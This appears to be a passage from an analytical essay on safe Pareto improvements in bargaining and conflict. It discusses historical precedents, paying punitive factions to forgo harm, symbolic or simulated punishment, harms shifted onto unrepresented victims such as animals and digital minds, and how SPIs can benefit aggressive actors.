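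Better delegates may also arrive too late. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that parties might fail to adopt SPIs before conflict breaks out, even if nothing prevents them from doing so. The members would also still have an incentive to give AI delegates tougher goals once conflict became less damaging.

### Human precedents

People have sometimes replaced fights with less harmful ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk names two possible precedents for SPIs. In single combat, two armies let a duel between champions decide the outcome. In counting coup, a practice among Plains peoples in North America, a warrior could win honour by touching an enemy and getting away. The Center mentions these only briefly and says that any comparison should also discuss important differences.

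Single combat is an SPI only if it roughly preserves each side's prospects. If the champions are evenly matched, A can expect half the prize from a duel. A would get 56% of the prize on average from a war, so it does better to refuse the duel. A simulated war avoids this problem by preserving A's 70% chance of winning. For a duel to replace the war, the army whose champion loses must also be willing to go home, although it could still fight.

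Counting coup shows how a less deadly act can earn honour that people might otherwise seek by killing, but that honour depended on the danger. A warrior would presumably have earned little by touching an enemy who had promised not to strike back, just as drivers in Chicken might win no admiration without the risk of a crash.

An election can also take the place of a war between armed factions, since the count gives some idea of how many people each side could mobilise. This benefits both sides only if votes are a good guide to strength, because a small faction with a powerful army might still prefer to fight.

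Kovařík asked why people don't use SPIs more, if they work. He suggested that people may use them without noticing, for example when they shout at each other instead of throwing punches, or throw punches instead of killing. But he recognised that fear of the police could also explain this restraint. Some uses may be illegal, because competition law generally bars companies from agreeing to avoid a costly price war. Others would involve blackmail, which people may not want to admit they are dealing with.

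In the discussion that followed, a commenter argued that people find it hard to make binding commitments or to act as though they had different goals. The commenter also pointed out that modern societies have largely removed people's ability to make threats, so people have less need to make threats harmless. On this explanation, SPIs would still have a role between factions with no common authority, but those factions would also have no courts to enforce an SPI.

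### Paying a faction to give up the harm

All these schemes assume that both sides prefer the substitute to the real conflict. In the successor AI example, B must prefer a fight for control to the doomsday device. If B would rather destroy everything than risk a world shaped by A's values, removing the device makes B worse off.

In the worked example, carrying out the threat costs the faction 2 and the target 30. Suppose the faction is punitive and values the target's suffering at v, and the substitute is for the faction to burn 2 of its own money. The target then avoids a loss of 30, but the faction loses v. If v is above zero, the substitute is a Pareto improvement only if somebody pays the faction at least v. If the target pays, it gains only if the payment is below 30.

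| Value of the harm to the faction, v | Faction's result from the real harm | Faction's result from the unpaid substitute | Smallest payment that leaves it no worse off | Target's loss with that payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 6 | −2 | 8 | 8 |
| 40 | 38 | −2 | 40 | 40, so the target would refuse |

The faction can replace part of what it burns with a less wasteful substitute. When v is 1, it could burn 1 instead of 2 and receive nothing. When v is 8, it could burn nothing and receive 6.

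A payment well above v would change how the faction bargains. The faction gets 10 if the target concedes. If the target refuses, the faction burns 2 and receives the payment, so it does better from a refusal when the payment is above 12. When v is 8, splitting the gain equally would set the payment at 19. The faction would then receive 17 after a refusal, and would do best to make demands that it expected the target to reject.

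Even a payment of exactly v undoes the protection that refusal provides if other factions can pretend to want the harm. A faction that gets nothing from the harm normally loses 2 when a target refuses, which is why refusal deters it. If it convinces the target that v is 8, it gains 6 overall, so it can profit by threatening a target that never concedes. A faction could also deliberately develop a real desire for the harm and claim the payment honestly.

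Uncertainty about v makes a guaranteed improvement expensive. Suppose the target knows only that v lies between 0 and 20. Only a payment of at least 20 is certain to leave the faction no worse off, even if v is nearly always close to 0. A smaller payment might be a sensible gamble, but it wouldn't be safe in the sense the theory requires.

Some people might refuse any payment because they regard the punishment as a duty and the money as a bribe. Others might believe that an authority that could punish heretics but doesn't is itself evil, and prefer no agreement to one that creates such an authority. If every individual counts as a separate party, one person with this view and one heretic who objects to punishment are enough to rule out any SPI that creates an authority able to punish heretics. Counting only whole factions as parties removes this veto, but the agreement may then leave some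 members worse off.

### Symbolic and simulated punishment

A faction might accept a smaller payment if the substitute gave it some of what it wanted from the harm. If a symbolic punishment is worth s to the faction, the smallest payment it would accept falls from v to v − s. If v is 8 and s is 5, the target would have to pay only 3, provided that the symbolic punishment did not leave the target worse off.

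How large s is probably depends on what the faction wants. A faction that wants its enemies publicly condemned might be content with a ceremony that declares them guilty, but one that wants them to suffer would get much less from it. In the survey of support for eternal punishment, some respondents chose unbearable pain that never ends, which suggests that they care about suffering itself. But the survey had no question about whether an imitation would satisfy them.

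The research on SPIs contains no test of this question. The fact that people burn effigies of those they hate doesn't show that an effigy replaces a real punishment, since it may be all they can reach, and burning it might even strengthen their anger. Baumann's example of people who react strongly to a burning flag suggests that symbols can matter a great deal, but those people want to protect something rather than punish someone. Better evidence would come from an experiment that offered supporters of severe punishment an imitation of it together with a payment, and measured how large the payment had to be for them to give up the real punishment.

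A fine might work better than a ceremony, because paying it is a real loss. Suppose the faction enjoys any loss the target suffers, including a financial one, at the same rate. If a loss of 30 is worth 8 to the faction, each unit of loss is worth about 0.27. A payment of 6.3 then gives it 6.3 in money and 1.7 in satisfaction, which add up to the 8 it would have gained from the harm. The payment is a little lower than 8, but it still rewards the faction for wanting to hurt people.

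Advanced technology might also allow a convincing simulation of punishment. If the simulated victim feels nothing and the faction knows this, the simulation is a more elaborate effigy. If others deceive the faction into believing the victim is real, the faction may feel satisfied without getting what it wanted. The deception would also have to survive any inspection the faction was entitled to make. A simulation detailed enough to suffer would only move the harm to a new victim.

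### Victims without a seat

An SPI guarantees an improvement only for the parties to it. Suppose two factions are heading for a war that would harm each of them by 3, and they instead agree to an arrangement that harms neither of them but harms animals by 100. This still counts as an SPI if neither faction cares about the animals. A surrogate goal can have the same flaw, because it only has to be harmless to the principal. A principal who doesn't care about strangers could use one to deflect threats toward them.

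Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that much past moral progress came from groups who protested and organised on their own behalf. People slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't protest or organise. Future digital minds might not protest either, since their designers could make them willing servants. People who don't yet exist can't object to decisions that affect them.

Others can bargain on the victims' behalf. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a minority who cared about digital minds could secure much better treatment for them if this required little of the majority. But the victims' protection then depends on what their advocates are willing to give up. Suppose a faction values inflicting a harm at 8 and the victims would lose 30. Victims with resources could offer up to 30 to prevent it. If they have none and their advocates would give up at most 5, the advocates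 can't offer enough to prevent the harm. Advocates who care more can offer more, but that makes them better targets for anyone willing to threaten the victims.

A guardian could hold a seat for those who can't represent themselves, but would need resources to bargain with or a veto over harmful options. If each digital mind had its own seat, a faction could gain votes by creating more minds that shared its values.

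### Cheaper conflict and bad actors

Conflict sometimes benefits people outside the dispute. Kovařík pointed out that companies could use SPIs to avoid competition that benefits their customers. He also asked whether an SPI could soften harmful threats without weakening useful ones, such as the threat of punishment that taxes and policing rely on. If criminals and police replaced arrests with a harmless substitute, both might avoid injuries, but the public would lose the protection that arrests provide.

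Factions that want to dominate or punish others could benefit in the same way. In the Demand Game, the SPI replaces a war with a payoff of −3 for each country with a harmless clash with a payoff of 1 for each. An aggressive government keeps the people and money it would have lost in the war, and can use them to raise an army for a later dispute. The Center on Long-Term Risk counts it as an advantage that SPIs can preserve each side's bargaining power, but that includes power a faction gained through violence.

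This worry applies less to a surrogate goal that leaves the threatener's losses unchanged. The faction still loses 2 when the target refuses, so it gains no more from threats than before. It can still extort concessions, as it could without the surrogate goal.

Opponents of an aggressive faction could refuse to join an SPI with it. If exhausting the faction matters enough to them, they would rather bear some of the costs of war than leave it intact, so the harmless substitute isn't a Pareto improvement for them. The punitive faction's calculation applies to them too, even if they want only to prevent later attacks.
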